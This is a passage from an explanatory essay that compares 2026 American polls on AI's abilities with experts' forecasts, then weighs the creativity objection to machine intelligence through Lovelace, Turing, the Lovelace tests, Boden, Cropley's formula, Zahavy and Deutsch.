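The July respondents also compared AI with humans at answering questions that require complex reasoning, and AI led by 5 points. Its lead over the average person was almost the same, so leaving out the word "average" made little difference on this question.

Other features of the polls may have mattered more. In May and June, YouGov also asked whether AI was advancing too quickly and whether it would harm the economy, which may have put people in a critical mood. In July, comparing AI with toddlers may have made it look clever. Some people also seem to have used the July questions to express their opinion of the person named. 52% said AI thinks better than Donald Trump, and Democrats and Republicans each rated AI more favorably when comparing it with the other party than with their own. Opinion may also have changed somewhat in seven weeks. To separate these explanations,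 YouGov would have to give each version of the question to a random half of the same sample.

Whatever the cause, it would be a mistake to treat either poll alone as the public's view of how AI compares with people now. On the spring question, only 10% also said AI was already "more intelligent than people". A person can think AI reasons better than most people and still not call it more intelligent than people.

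In the May–June poll, younger adults rated AI more highly than older adults did. Among adults under 45, 48% said AI was at least as good as humans at thinking and reasoning, and 38% said it was worse. Among adults 45 and older, 31% said it was at least as good and 47% said it was worse.

### Can AI be creative?

In the July poll, YouGov asked whether AI was better or worse than people at three kinds of question. For questions that need factual knowledge, 44% said better and 18% said worse. For complex reasoning, 33% said better and 28% said worse. Creativity was the only kind for which more people said worse (37%) than better (25%). People who use AI a lot were more likely to favor it on all three.

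In the spring, YouGov found that 38% of Americans trusted AI a great deal or a fair amount to "create original ideas", while 52% trusted it not much or not at all. Trust was lower for making ethical decisions (23%) and higher for providing accurate information (47%). Adults under 30 were the most divided about original ideas, with 21% trusting AI a great deal and 28% not at all, compared with 5% and 21% of those 65 and over.

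In the same poll, people compared AI with professionals, now and in ten years. The table combines "much" and "somewhat" better or worse, so rounding may put a figure off by a point.

| Task | Better now | Worse now | Better in ten years | Worse in ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Creating visual art | 22% | 43% | 24% | 37% |
| Writing TV scripts | 14% | 46% | 19% | 42% |
| Composing music | 14% | 46% | 17% | 42% |
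| Writing novels | 13% | 51% | 17% | 45% |
| Writing stand-up comedy | 8% | 55% | 10% | 49% |
| Conducting scientific research | 26% | 39% | 28% | 33% |
| Translating languages | 47% | 19% | 45% | 20% |
| Driving cars | 14% | 54% | 22% | 41% |
| Judging court cases | 10% | 57% | 13% | 52% |

Americans don't seem to think creativity is the only thing machines lack. They rate AI poorly at every kind of art on the list, but just as poorly at driving and judging court cases. Driving scores worse than visual art, and scientific research, which can take a great deal of creativity, scores better than any of the arts.

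They also expect little to change. While 51% think AI is worse than professional novelists now, 45% think it will still be worse in ten years. Expectations were somewhat higher in August 2025, when YouGov (2025) asked the same question about the next decade. Then, 28% expected AI to be better than professionals at visual art, compared with 24% in 2026, and 34% expected it to be better at scientific research, compared with 28% in 2026.

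These are opinions of AI's work in general. People may judge an actual poem or picture differently, and a label saying that a machine made it can also influence their judgment.

Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) likewise reports that Americans rate AI below people on every task the survey covered in both 2023 and 2026. The share who think AI is worse fell by seven percentage points for driving a car, six for financial advice and five for medical advice. Most of the shift was to the answer "about as well as people", and the share who think AI is better hardly changed.

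In the most lopsided result, 83% of respondents to YouGov's May–June poll agreed that AI cannot know what love, work, friendship or responsibility mean. The statement came from Pope Leo XIV's encyclical on AI, but YouGov did not tell respondents whose it was. People tend to agree with statements in polls, but only 22% of these respondents agreed with the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's claim that everyone on Earth will die if anybody builds artificial superintelligence.

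Many people who agreed with the pope also expect a great deal of AI. In the same poll, 65% agreed with Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, that AI will open up ways of doing things that we cannot even imagine today. In Bryson Gillette's survey, 67% expected superhuman AI. If that figure and the 83% who agreed with the pope describe the same population, about half of Americans or more (at least 83 + 67 − 100 = 50%) think both that AI doesn't know what love means and that it will one day outperform the best people at almost all cognitive tasks.

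The belief that machines will never be conscious is also a minority view. In the spring poll, 7% of Americans said some AI systems were already conscious, 33% said AI definitely or probably would become conscious, and 33% said it definitely or probably wouldn't. The rest were not sure.

### The forecast for 2026

The Centre for the Governance of AI's 2018 survey also asked when HLMI would arrive. GovAI's *High-level machine intelligence* defines it as machines that perform "almost all tasks that are economically relevant today" better than the median human. The median respondent gave it a 54% chance of arriving by 2028, 70% by 2038 and 88% by 2068. GovAI used the curve-fitting method that Grace and colleagues had applied to experts' forecasts to combine the answers. The public's combined probability reached 50% in 2026, compared with 2061 for the experts surveyed in 2016.

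Part of this 35-year gap must come from the definitions, since the experts were forecasting machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people. GovAI doubts that this explains much, and says that a 2017 pilot survey using the experts' definition had similar results. But the pilot definition it quotes, systems with "the intelligence of an average human being", sets a far lower standard. A fairer comparison is with Müller and Bostrom's easier version of HLMI, for which the experts' median year was 2040, still 14 years later than the public's.

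The gap may exist because many people had no firm view and put down something near 50% for ten years ahead. The format of the question probably does not explain it. GovAI asked for probabilities at fixed years, the format that drew later dates from AI researchers. If it affects the public in the same way, the other format would have led GovAI's respondents to give answers that implied even earlier dates.

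By late 2026, HLMI as GovAI defined it had not arrived, if only because so much paid work is physical. The forecast may still have been a good one, since events with a 50% chance often fail to happen. LLMs can now easily ask the subtle common-sense questions a travel agent would ask, which was GovAI's own example of a relevant task. Public First's *What does the public* reports that 55% of respondents in an undated American poll expected AI to reach a human level of intelligence by the end of the 2030s, almost the same as the 56% a year earlier.

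### Where the public and experts differ

In 2018 the public expected human-level machines much sooner than experts did. On more specific questions, the public now tends to expect slower progress than experts do. Stanford HAI compared the public's forecasts with those of experts on the LEAP panel. On questions about AI's capabilities, the two groups agreed only 9% of the time, and when they disagreed, the public expected slower progress in 71% of cases. The experts' forecast of AI's 2030 score on a test of difficult mathematics problems was 25 points higher than the public's. But the public gave AI a better chance than the experts did of solving one of the Millennium Prize problems, a set of famous questions in mathematics.

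Experts' forecast dates for HLMI have moved earlier since then, but the change from 2018 also reflects differences in the questions. It is easier to say that machines will match people in ten years, when nobody specifies what the machines must do, than to guess a test score.

The public also seems more willing than experts to rule out AI ever reaching such milestones. In the spring of 2026, 27% of Americans thought it not very likely or not likely at all that AI would ever become more intelligent than people. In Müller and Bostrom's survey, only 4% of experts said that the probability of HLMI would never reach 50%. The public was asked about a harder milestone, so some of this difference would remain even if both groups believed the same things.

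Stanford HAI cites a 2024 Pew Research Center survey in which 48% of AI experts, but only 20% of American adults, expected AI to have a positive effect on arts and entertainment over the next twenty years. This is the clearest comparison of expert and public opinion on AI and the arts, though it measures expectations about AI's effect rather than its artistic ability.

AI researchers and the public also disagree about which creative work is harder for machines. In 2023, researchers expected AI to write a bestselling novel long before it could produce publishable theorems. By contrast, twice as many Americans in 2026 said that AI was better than professionals at scientific research as said so about writing novels.

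## What is the creativity objection, and where does it come from?

A person can think poorly of the novels and music that AI produces today without believing that machines will never match human intelligence. It takes an argument to get from the first opinion to the second. One such argument, the creativity objection, runs as follows:

1. A machine cannot match human intelligence unless it is creative.
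2. Nothing is creative unless it has some feature X.
3. No machine can have X.
4. Therefore, no machine can match human intelligence.

The conclusion follows if each word keeps the same meaning throughout, so an opponent has to reject a premise or show that a word changes meaning. To support the "never" in the conclusion, the third premise has to cover every possible machine, not only today's LLMs.

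People who make the creativity objection mean different things by creativity. In the origination version, it is the ability to do something that one's makers did not program. In the recombination version, it is the ability to produce more than a rearrangement of existing work. In the inner-life version, it is understanding, experience or intention. Opponents answer each version differently.

| Version | Reply that rejects premise 2 | Reply that rejects premise 3 |
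|---|---|---|
| Origination | People also depend on what they inherited and what others taught them | Machines can learn, and can do things nobody foresaw |
| Recombination | Human artists rearrange existing work too | Trained systems can go beyond their data |
| Inner-life | Only the quality and novelty of the work matter | A machine could have an inner life |

Few opponents attack the first premise, and Boden's view that creativity is part of ordinary intelligence supports it. Mark Riedl, a computer scientist at Georgia Tech who studies storytelling programs, argued in New Scientist's *How Creative Is Your Computer?* (2014) that creativity should be the benchmark for humanlike intelligence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test*, however, raises the question of whether intelligent creatures elsewhere in the universe would need every ability on a human list, and calls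 it chauvinistic to insist that they enjoy the same things we do. This is a good reply to the view that nothing can be intelligent without human creativity, but a weaker one to the claim that machines cannot match *human* intelligence, since people do create things.

The British mathematician Alan Turing described the general pattern in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), which introduced the Turing test. He wrote that critics grant that machines can do everything mentioned so far, but insist that "you will never be able to make one to do X". His examples of X included having a sense of humor, falling in love and doing "something really new". Turing thought that people rarely supported these claims and were mostly generalizing from the machines they had seen, which were ugly and useful for only one narrow purpose. He compared them to English children who decide that everybody speaks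 English and that it is silly to learn French. The comparison is fair when the only evidence for the third premise is experience with existing machines.

### What Lovelace wrote

The origination version usually starts from a remark by Ada Lovelace, an English mathematician. In 1840 the inventor Charles Babbage lectured in Turin on his Analytical Engine, a general-purpose mechanical computer that he designed but never finished. Luigi Menabrea, an Italian military engineer, published an account of the lectures in French in 1842. Lovelace translated it into English in 1843 and, working closely with Babbage, added her own long notes.

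In *Notes by the Translator* (1843), Lovelace warned against exaggerating the powers of the Analytical Engine. People tend to overrate a remarkable new thing, she wrote, and then undervalue it once it disappoints them. She wrote that the Engine had "no pretensions whatever to originate anything", though it could do "whatever we know how to order it to perform". It could follow a mathematical analysis but not anticipate new mathematical relations or truths.

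A person had to know the procedure in advance, but not the answer. Punched cards, like those that control the pattern in a Jacquard loom, would determine which operations the engine carried out and in what order. Lovelace worked out, for example, how it could calculate the Bernoulli numbers, a sequence in which a formula gives each number from the earlier ones. The engine could continue indefinitely and reach numbers that nobody had computed. She also hoped it would prevent mistakes in astronomy, where three astronomers' calculations of about 295 quantities describing the Moon's motion agreed exactly on only 101.

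Lovelace did not rule out machine-made art either. She thought it might compose music as long and as complex as anyone liked if someone could express the relations between musical sounds in a form it could process. She is therefore a poor source for the claim that machines can never produce good music. Her remark was about one machine and who has to supply its method.

### Hartree and the word "only"

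A century later, the physicist and computer pioneer Douglas Hartree brought the remark into the debate about electronic computers. In November 1946 he wrote to *The Times* to oppose the phrase "electronic brain", arguing that the machines "can only do precisely what they are instructed to do". He quoted Lovelace in support of this view in his 1949 book on calculating machines. Gonçalves (2024) writes in *Turing's Test, a Beautiful Thought Experiment* that Hartree was apparently the first twentieth-century computer pioneer to acknowledge her work. Gonçalves adds in *Lady Lovelace's Objection* that Hartree used her notes to play down Turing's claims that machines could rival people in abilities considered distinctly human.

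Yet Hartree was more careful in the book than in his letter. In a passage Turing quotes, he wrote that Lovelace's remark does not rule out electronic equipment that will "think for itself" or learn, and he called the possibility of such a machine an exciting question. Turing agreed with him completely on this point. So the argument Turing called "Lady Lovelace's objection" goes further than both Lovelace's remark and Hartree's considered opinion of it.

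Lovelace wrote that the engine can do whatever we know how to order it to do. In the popular version, a machine can *only* do what we know how to order it to do, and that added word accounts for much of the difference. In a 1951 BBC talk, *Can Digital Computers Think?*, Turing admitted that the rest of her passage tempts one to add the "only". He accepted that a machine does only what we order it to do, apart from faults. But he argued that people can give orders without knowing what will come of them, just as a gardener can plant a seed without understanding germination.

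### Surprise, foresight and learning

In the 1950 paper, Turing first considered the complaint that machines never do anything really new. He asked who could be certain that their own "original work" was not the growth of a seed planted by teaching, or the result of following well-known principles. This casts doubt on the second premise. If originality means owing nothing to one's makers and teachers, people may not have it either, in which case human creativity cannot require it.

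Turing thought a better version of the complaint was that a machine can never take us by surprise. He answered that machines surprised him "with great frequency", often because he had calculated hastily and guessed wrong, for example about a voltage. A critic might credit the surprise to a creative act in Turing's mind rather than to the machine. Turing replied that appreciating a surprise from a person or a book takes just as much of a creative act.

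He also thought the critics wrongly assumed that anyone who knows a fact immediately knows everything that follows from it. If that were true, programmers could never learn anything new by running their own programs. But a person can know every rule of chess and still not know how to win from a given position.

The point about surprise is a weak answer to Lovelace herself, because she had already allowed for results that nobody knew in advance, provided that somebody knew the procedure. Surprise is also easy to produce. Turing had written a short program that answered any sixteen-figure number with another one, and he defied anyone to predict its replies from the earlier ones, but nobody would call those replies creative. Bringsjord, Bello and Ferrucci made a related criticism in *Creativity, the Turing Test, and the (Better) Lovelace Test* (2001). They called Turing's answer "mysterious"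 at best and "incompetent" at worst, because a machine can surprise people through their own carelessness or a rare fault without originating anything.

Turing's argument about learning is much better. He suggested that engineers could program something like a child's mind and then educate it, instead of programming an adult mind. They could build it so that a reward makes the events just before it more likely to happen again and a punishment makes them less likely, which is close to how developers now use reinforcement learning. Turing had tried this on a simple machine and taught it a few things, though he thought his teaching method was too unorthodox for the experiment to count as a real success. He expected that the teacher would often be "very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside". The machine would still run on fixed rules, but it would use them to change other, more temporary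 rules.

With an LLM, the programmer lacks the procedure as well as the answer. Engineers write the training program, but they do not choose the billions of numbers it produces. If the model then proves a theorem that none of them could prove, they cannot have known how to order it to do so, except in the sense that a teacher "orders" a student to solve a problem. The popular version of Lovelace's remark, which adds the word "only", is therefore false of such a system.

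A defender of the objection can reply that the engineers still deserve the credit because they set up the learning. But by that reasoning, a scientist's parents and teachers would deserve the credit for her discoveries. In the BBC talk, Turing said that if a program did something interesting that nobody had anticipated, he would be inclined to say the machine had originated it.

None of this proves that machines can have many good ideas of their own, and Turing did not claim it did. He compared most minds to an atomic pile below critical size, where a disturbance from outside dies away. An idea given to such a mind produces, on average, less than one idea in return, while a few "supercritical" minds turn one idea into a whole theory. He did not know whether a machine could be made supercritical, and he described the comparison as a recitation meant to encourage belief, not as a convincing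 argument.

### A test for the designers

Bringsjord and his co-authors wanted a way to check for origination. Their complaint about the Turing test was that it encourages trickery, since programmers can build something that fools judges while knowing perfectly well that it has no mind. It is harder to fool the programmers themselves, so the Lovelace test makes them the judges. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets it out, an artificial agent A, designed by a human H, passes if:

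- A produces an output;
- A produces it by a process that it can repeat, and not through a fluke hardware error;
- H, or someone with H's knowledge and resources, cannot explain how A produced it from A's architecture, stored knowledge and core functions.

In an interview, Mind Matters' *Thinking Machines?* (2020), Bringsjord gave the example of a programmer who types in a sonnet for the program to output at a suitable point in a conversation. Someone chatting with the program might be impressed, but the programmer would know where the sonnet came from, so the program fails.

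Modern AI systems seem to pass this test too easily. The developers of an LLM know its architecture and how they trained it, but they usually cannot explain why it chose one line of a poem over another. They often can't explain a dull sentence or a wrong answer either, and these would also pass, because the three conditions do not require the output to be good.

*The Lovelace 2.0 Test of Artificial Creativity and Intelligence* (Riedl, 2014) reports the opposite criticism, that no machine can ever pass, because anyone with the resources to build a system could also explain its output, given enough time. Even if the system learns, they could work out what data it would have needed to produce it.

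These two criticisms depend on different ideas of what counts as an explanation. The encyclopedia entry points out that nobody can explain every detail of what a long program does, such as why it printed 3.16 and not 3.17. If H's explanation needs that much detail, a great many programs pass. If H only has to say that the computer took an input, processed it and gave an answer, no computer passes, but the same explanation fits a novelist. Bringsjord and his co-authors would need to name a level of explanation at which people and machines differ, and according to the entry there is no reason to think one exists.

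Bringsjord accepted in the interview that deep learning, the method behind LLMs, required an update. He proposed replacing the actual developers with an ideal observer who fully understands everything that went into the system. If even this observer could not explain the work, the machine would have done something astonishing. He compared this to neuroscientists' inability to explain how John Updike came to write a particular page of *The Witches of Eastwick*.

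Using an ideal observer as the standard prevents systems from passing merely because their developers are ignorant, but it probably prevents anything else from passing too. An observer who knew every number in a digital computer, including any random ones, and could calculate without limit could always work out what the computer would do next. If the brain is a physical system, a similar observer might be able to account for Updike. The comparison with neuroscience is also uneven, because it sets what actual scientists know about brains against what an ideal observer would know about machines.

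In the second part of his Mind Matters interview, Bringsjord gave another reason why black-box systems do not pass. The example was AlphaGo, a Google DeepMind program that made a famously unconventional move against the Go champion Lee Sedol. Bringsjord said that people cannot follow how AlphaGo chooses its moves, but that Go is "intrinsically easy" in the sense that an algorithm for perfect play exists and would work given enough time. He said much the same about a car that learns to stay in its lane. A novel would be different, he said, because nobody has an algorithm for writing one like Flannery O'Connor's.

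This amounts to a new condition about the task, and it excludes too much. A simple algorithm can also find proofs in mathematics by going through every possible proof in order of length until one works. It would take far too long to be useful, but so would the algorithm for perfect play in Go. By Bringsjord's reasoning, finding a brilliant proof would therefore be intrinsically easy for a mathematician.

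He told his interviewer that a machine-written novel "of the right sort" would get his attention, once he had checked that it did not contain stored passages from Proust or anyone else. He also said that consciousness is part of deep creativity. Turing had suspected that when critics said a machine could never do something, their real objection was often about consciousness. When he described a method the machine might use, they tended to dismiss it as "rather base" because it was mechanical.

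### Riedl's revision

Riedl's version of the test judges the work itself rather than who can explain it. A human evaluator chooses a type of work, such as a story or a painting, and sets any number of constraints in natural language. Riedl's example is a story in which aliens abduct a boy and the girl he loves saves the world with help from a talking cat. The machine passes if the evaluator agrees that the result is a story and meets all the constraints. A referee who knows the art form can veto demands that would be unrealistic for an average person.

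The work does not have to be beautiful, or better than an unskilled amateur's. Riedl thinks even this requires much of what makes up human intelligence, because a storyteller needs common sense, planning, and some grasp of what characters think and feel. In 2014 no story generator could pass, since most had to be given a description of the story's world first. An LLM in 2026 can write the talking-cat story in seconds.

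To compare systems, each evaluator starts with one constraint, adds another for each new test and stops when the machine fails. If evaluator i stops at test nᵢ, the score is the average, Σ nᵢ / |H|, where |H| is the number of evaluators. If three evaluators stop at the fourth, sixth and eighth tests, the score is 6. Riedl calls the score the mean number of challenges passed, but the formula also counts the failed test, so the machine in this example passed an average of 5.

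Riedl set no score at which a machine becomes intelligent, but *The Lovelace Test of Intelligence* (2025) treats doing no worse than an average person as compelling evidence of intelligence. Either way, the revised test examines a claim about performance that anyone can check. It is little help in judging whether a machine can make great art, since the standard is an amateur's, and it will not persuade someone who thinks the programmers deserve the credit whatever the machine produces.

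### "Never" as a reply to a forecast

In 2017 New Scientist reported on a survey, apparently the 2016 one by Grace and colleagues, in which AI researchers expected machines to outperform humans at every task by around 2060. *Yet another misguided prediction about AI*, a blog post from the REINS research project at Utrecht University, rejected the forecast. The writer thought it obvious that "computers of the kind we have now" would never write good poems, do philosophy, understand mathematics, give psychological advice, mourn or show compassion.

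The list mixes claims about performance with claims about inner states. Readers can judge a poem, and patients can say whether advice helped them, but nobody can directly observe whether a machine mourns. Understanding mathematics could be either kind of claim. Since the survey was about accomplishing tasks, an inability would count against the forecast only if it prevented a machine from doing some task.

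The post's reason is close to the origination version. The writer argued that AI had improved mainly because of faster computers and more data, but that the machines were still "limited and deterministic". Determinism can't be the problem by itself, because few people would think that adding randomness makes a machine creative. Turing had already recommended including a random element in learning machines, and LLMs usually pick each token by a weighted random draw.

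The claim is modest if "of the kind we have now" refers to the AI methods of 2017, because systems built on later methods could not prove it wrong. However, the post attributes the limit to the computational concepts on which current machines rely. If that means digital computation in general, the claim covers every program that could ever run on a digital computer, including those that use learning methods developed since 2017.

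The writer also criticized people on the other side for having no argument except that AI keeps getting better. This is partly fair, since a trend can stop. But the post opens with tasks that computers will "never" do and ends by calling these machines "unlikely" to manage every human task. A survey respondent who believed the first claim would have to put the probability of HLMI on such machines at zero for every date, while one who believed the second could give it a small chance by 2060 and perhaps a larger one later.

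## Can a system trained on human work produce something new?

According to the recombination version of the creativity objection, an LLM's poems are not original, even if nobody programmed them, because the model only rearranges its training data. *Why I no longer find rationalist AI safety arguments*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, contrasts people, who invent explanations, with LLMs, which "remix what exists in their training corpus".

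A critic who says that AI only rearranges pieces of human work has to say what the pieces are. Every English novel rearranges the same 26 letters and mostly the same words, and nobody thinks it unoriginal for that reason. If the pieces are ideas, people rearrange those too. Iliya Rybchin, an AI consultant quoted in Live Science's *Will AI ever be more creative than humans?*, argues that novelists and chefs recombine what they have read, tasted and learned, and that this is nearly all there is to creativity. To separate people from machines, the critic must show that people sometimes do something other than recombine.

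### Combining, exploring and transforming

Critics often describe that something else using Boden's classification, which distinguishes three kinds of creativity. Combinational creativity combines familiar ideas in unfamiliar ways, as in the puns and poetic images mentioned in IAI's *AI artificial imagination*. The girl who compared sleep to knitting was being creative in this way, since she already knew about both.

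Exploratory creativity takes place within what Boden calls a conceptual space, a structured style of thought that people absorb from their culture, such as a kind of music or a scientific theory. She points out, in a passage quoted by The Marginalian (2026), that such a space allows many thoughts nobody has yet had. A composer who writes a new fugue by the rules of Bach's time is exploring a conceptual space.

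Transformational creativity changes the rules so that previously unthinkable ideas become possible. For two thousand years, geometers accepted Euclid's assumption that exactly one parallel to a line runs through any point outside it. In the nineteenth century, a few mathematicians dropped the assumption and found consistent geometries in which the angles of a triangle do not add up to 180 degrees. In *Can computer models help us to understand human creativity?* (National Humanities Center, 2010), Boden describes the deepest cases of creativity as thoughts that a person could not have had before, given the conceptual spaces in their mind.

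Critics usually accept that machines can achieve the first two kinds of creativity, because training gives them more ideas than any person has and thousands of examples of each style. But those examples follow existing rules, so it is hard to see how a model could learn to make new rules from them. *Has the Creativity of Large-Language Models peaked?* (2025) describes the resulting view that reliance on existing data confines generative AI to "incremental creativity". It cites Boden's 2009 article among the sources for this criticism, which is odd because Boden wrote there that AI can model all three kinds, though she added that nobody may ever manage to engineer a new Shakespeare.

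The critics' reasoning also has a gap, because the training data include many accounts of people changing the rules. A model could learn from these to drop an assumption and see what follows, then apply that technique where nobody has. A program can easily break rules by deleting assumptions at random, but recognizing the rare change that proves useful is much harder. Whether a change counts as transformation also depends on where one draws the boundary of the space. Dropping Euclid's assumption transformed geometry, but it can also be described as exploring the larger space of consistent sets of axioms.

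### Cropley's ceiling

David Cropley, a professor of engineering innovation at the University of South Australia, gave the recombination version a mathematical form in 2025. Dolan (2025) explains in *A mathematical ceiling limits generative AI to amateur-level creativity* that Cropley starts from the standard definition of a creative product as both original and effective. He then considers how an LLM might complete "The cat sat on the…". The word "mat" fits but is expected, while "red wrench" is unexpected but makes little sense.

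Cropley treats effectiveness as rising with a word's probability and novelty as falling by the same amount, and he multiplies the two. If p is the probability, then:

creativity = effectiveness × novelty = p(1 − p)

The slope of this curve, 1 − 2p, is zero at p = 0.5, where the product reaches its maximum of 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1. Cropley matches this score to the boundary between what psychologists call the "little-c" creativity of everyday amateurs and the "Pro-c" creativity of professionals.

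In a statement from the University of South Australia (2025), Cropley says that an LLM "never will" produce something truly original and effective. But according to the same statement, the claim is limited to "current design principles", and expert-level creativity would require a new architecture. So even if the argument is sound, it applies only to present methods and leaves open what other machines could do.

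The algebra is correct, but probability is a poor measure of effectiveness. If ten words would complete a line of verse equally well and a model gives each a probability of 0.1, the formula gives each an effectiveness of only 0.1. With twenty equally good words, each would have an effectiveness of 0.05, even though it would fit the line just as well as before.

The formula also measures novelty against the model's own predictions. A novelist who has planned a shocking last sentence for months is not surprised when she types it, though her readers may be. Cropley also applies the trade-off only to machines. In Dolan's account, human creators can combine extreme novelty with extreme effectiveness, so the gap between people and LLMs comes from that assumption rather than the calculation.

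Even if the ceiling were correct for single words, it would not apply to whole texts. Suppose a model makes twenty choices in a row and each time picks an option with a probability of 0.5, where Cropley's score is highest. The probability of that exact sequence is 0.5²⁰, or about one in a million. If every choice has a probability of 0.9, it takes about 131 choices, roughly a paragraph, to reach the same figure. A series of expected choices can therefore produce a very improbable text. Applying the formula to the whole text would not help, because nearly every long text would then have an effectiveness close to zero, however good it was.

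*LLM generation novelty through the lens of semantic similarity* (2025) found that when small language models wrote without a passage to continue, their longer outputs generally resembled the training data less than their shorter ones did.

Improbable text is not necessarily creative. *Death of the Novel(ty)* (2025) draws on 8,618 annotations by expert writers, who read human and AI text closely. Among the expressions in the top quarter for new word sequences, the writers found only about 9% creative. In text from open-source LLMs, but not in human text, newer wording also tended to suit its context less well. This resembles the trade-off Cropley describes, but it looks like a tendency of particular models, which better training might reduce.

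*Galton's Law of Mediocrity* (2025) argues less formally that training on next-token likelihood favors common patterns and suppresses rare ones. Prediction training alone should not do this. It reduces the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gives to the token that actually comes next, and that average is lowest when the model's probabilities match the real frequencies. If writers continue a sentence in a certain way once in a thousand times, a perfectly trained model gives that continuation a probability of 0.001, and drawing at random from the model's probabilities will produce it about that often. Rare choices become rarer when developers weight the draw toward the most likely tokens or train the model on ratings from people who like familiar answers, and developers can change both practices.

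### Models that search and check

Cropley assumes that the system either always picks the most likely token or samples in a simple way. Dolan mentions reinforcement learning only as a subject for future research, although developers already used it widely in 2025.

Reinforcement learning changes what p means, because a step can become probable by earning high scores, even if nobody has written it before. Such a step is effective but hardly novel by the formula, though it may also be novel compared with everything people have written.

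Adding search and checking makes the formula even less relevant. Suppose only one in a thousand of a model's attempts at a proof is correct. A single attempt will almost certainly fail, but if the model makes 5,000 independent attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 99.3%

If a program then discards the faulty proofs, the system delivers a correct proof that the model was unlikely to generate. Google DeepMind used this method, combining language models with the proof checker Lean, to solve nine open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, according to IO+'s *Three major breakthroughs that AI helped make possible* (2026).

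Replying to the news about Cropley, Raggett (2025) accepted that LLMs are limited to what is likely given their training data, but similarly wondered whether a person or another AI agent could guide them by criteria other than likelihood.

This works best where checking is reliable. No program can check a novel as Lean checks a proof, so a system that writes fiction has to rely on ratings from people or from another model, and both may favor familiar work. So Cropley's conclusion may be closer to the truth for novels than for mathematics, though not because of his formula.

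### What theorists have shown about going beyond the data

Some recent theoretical papers state that models cannot go beyond their data. *The Novelty Horizon H_N* (2026) lists three conditions, any one of which puts a task beyond what a model can reliably do. One is that the task concerns events, theories, measurements or data that first became available after the model's training cutoff.

This is reasonable for measurements, since people can't reliably state the results of next year's experiments either, but it is much more doubtful for theories. The paper assumes that a model is a "statistical interpolator" that can't extrapolate beyond its training data, and anyone who rejects the recombination version will reject that assumption. The condition also seems to cover a proof that nobody had found before the cutoff, and models have since produced such proofs.

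*Generating in the Limit with Infinitely Many Hallucinations* (2026) gives a more favorable result for machines. In its mathematical model, a "language" is a set of valid strings. An adversary reveals these strings over time, and a generator has to produce others without knowing the language. A "novel" generator may output only strings the adversary has not yet revealed. The adversary can keep it from covering the whole language by revealing strings first, but in one special case an algorithm can still cover half.

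So a system that learns only from examples can keep producing valid new strings forever. But this result only concerns exploration, because the target language is fixed from the start and the generator never has to change the rules.

*ALPS* (2026) tests models on problems they cannot have memorized. Each problem gives a newly made mathematical law, and the solver must construct an infinite structure that obeys it or prove that none exists. A program checks the answer. The best LLM solved 14% of the easier problems and constructed nothing for the hard ones. The 14% is hard to explain if models only repeat stored answers, but the low scores suggest they are still weak at this kind of invention.

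### Theories that run ahead of the data

Felin and Holweg (2024) argue in *Theory Is All You Need* that AI predicts from data about the past, whereas people form causal theories and use them to decide which new data to look for. Felin and Holweg use the term "data–belief asymmetry" for the mismatch between what the data support and what a person believes.

Their main example is heavier-than-air flight. By 1900, attempts at powered flight had failed, and simple extrapolation would have predicted more failures. The Wright brothers experimented because they thought the problem could be solved. When their gliders produced less lift than they expected from published figures, they built a wind tunnel and tested some two hundred small wings. The resulting data helped them design a working airplane, and it existed only because they had already thought it worth collecting.

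Felin and Holweg describe well what a system lacks if it only predicts text. But engineers can program a system to run an experiment when even a small chance of success makes it worthwhile, so it could test wings without believing in flight against the evidence. Reinforcement learning already includes trying actions whose results are uncertain. The evidence in 1900 was also partly encouraging, since birds fly and Otto Lilienthal had made many successful glides. And inventors of perpetual motion machines also believed things that the data did not support. A good theory is what matters, and Felin and Holweg would need to show that a machine cannot produce one.

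In *LLMs can't jump*, Zahavy (2026), who works at Google DeepMind, uses Einstein's general theory of relativity to argue that current LLMs cannot make the creative leap that abduction requires. Abduction means inventing a hypothesis to explain something surprising. He thinks current AI is good at induction, which finds general patterns in data, and rapidly improving at deduction, which derives consequences from premises.

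He argues that induction would not have led to general relativity, because Newton's theory of gravity fitted the data almost perfectly. The one known anomaly was a tiny shift in Mercury's orbit, which astronomers blamed on an undiscovered planet they called Vulcan. A system trained to reduce its prediction errors would have had almost no error to reduce.

Zahavy thinks a modern LLM could plausibly derive general relativity if someone gave it Einstein's assumptions of 1915. But he argues that it could not have come up with those assumptions, above all the equivalence principle. Einstein imagined a person falling from a roof, for whom gravity seems to vanish, and concluded that gravity and acceleration are locally indistinguishable. Zahavy thinks this required mentally simulating physical experience, which LLMs can't do. He hopes that future "world models", which simulate an environment that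 an AI agent can act in, will provide this ability, so he too is arguing only against present methods.

Zahavy also concedes that an AI could plausibly have noticed that Newton's physics conflicted with the theory of electromagnetism. This weakens his case, because the conflict would have given the AI a reason to look for a new theory even though the measurements gave none. As evidence that language isn't enough, he quotes Einstein's remark that words seemed to play no role in his thinking. But that is evidence about how Einstein reached his theory, and it doesn't rule out reaching it another way.

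### Deutsch: creativity is missing, but a program can have it

The physicist David Deutsch agrees that today's systems lack creativity, but he is certain that machines can have it. Deutsch (2019) uses "thinking" only for processes that can create explanatory knowledge, and argues that all thinking beings, biological or artificial, must create it in fundamentally the same way.

Deutsch thinks AGI is possible because computation is universal. A universal computer with enough time and memory can simulate any physical process to any desired accuracy. The brain is a physical system, so some program can do whatever the brain does, including creating new explanations. In *David Deutsch & Steven Pinker (First Ever Public Dialogue)*, a conversation published by Walker, Deutsch says of himself, "I am a computer program." If he is right, the third premise of the creativity objection is false, even if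 LLMs turn out to be uncreative.

Even so, Deutsch is not optimistic about current research. The summary of his talk in *Knowledge Creation and its Risks* (Deutsch and Siskin) includes the claims that AGI is inevitable but very hard, and that "progress in AI is not progress in AGI". In his essay *Creative blocks*, he argues that nobody can specify the ability to create new explanations the way programmers specify everything else a program does. A programmer can say exactly what counts as winning at chess, but nobody can say what the next great explanation will be without already having it.

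But it is often possible to recognize a solution without being able to specify it in advance. Lean can check a proof that nobody has seen before, and developers can train a model on the result. This is harder in physics, where testing an explanation may take years of experiments.

Deutsch also denies that any test of behavior can identify AGI. According to *AGI and the Beginning of Infinity*, his reason is that an observer cannot tell how much of the knowledge in a program's output came from its input and how much the program created. One way around this problem is to control the input.

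### Could a machine of 1911 discover general relativity?

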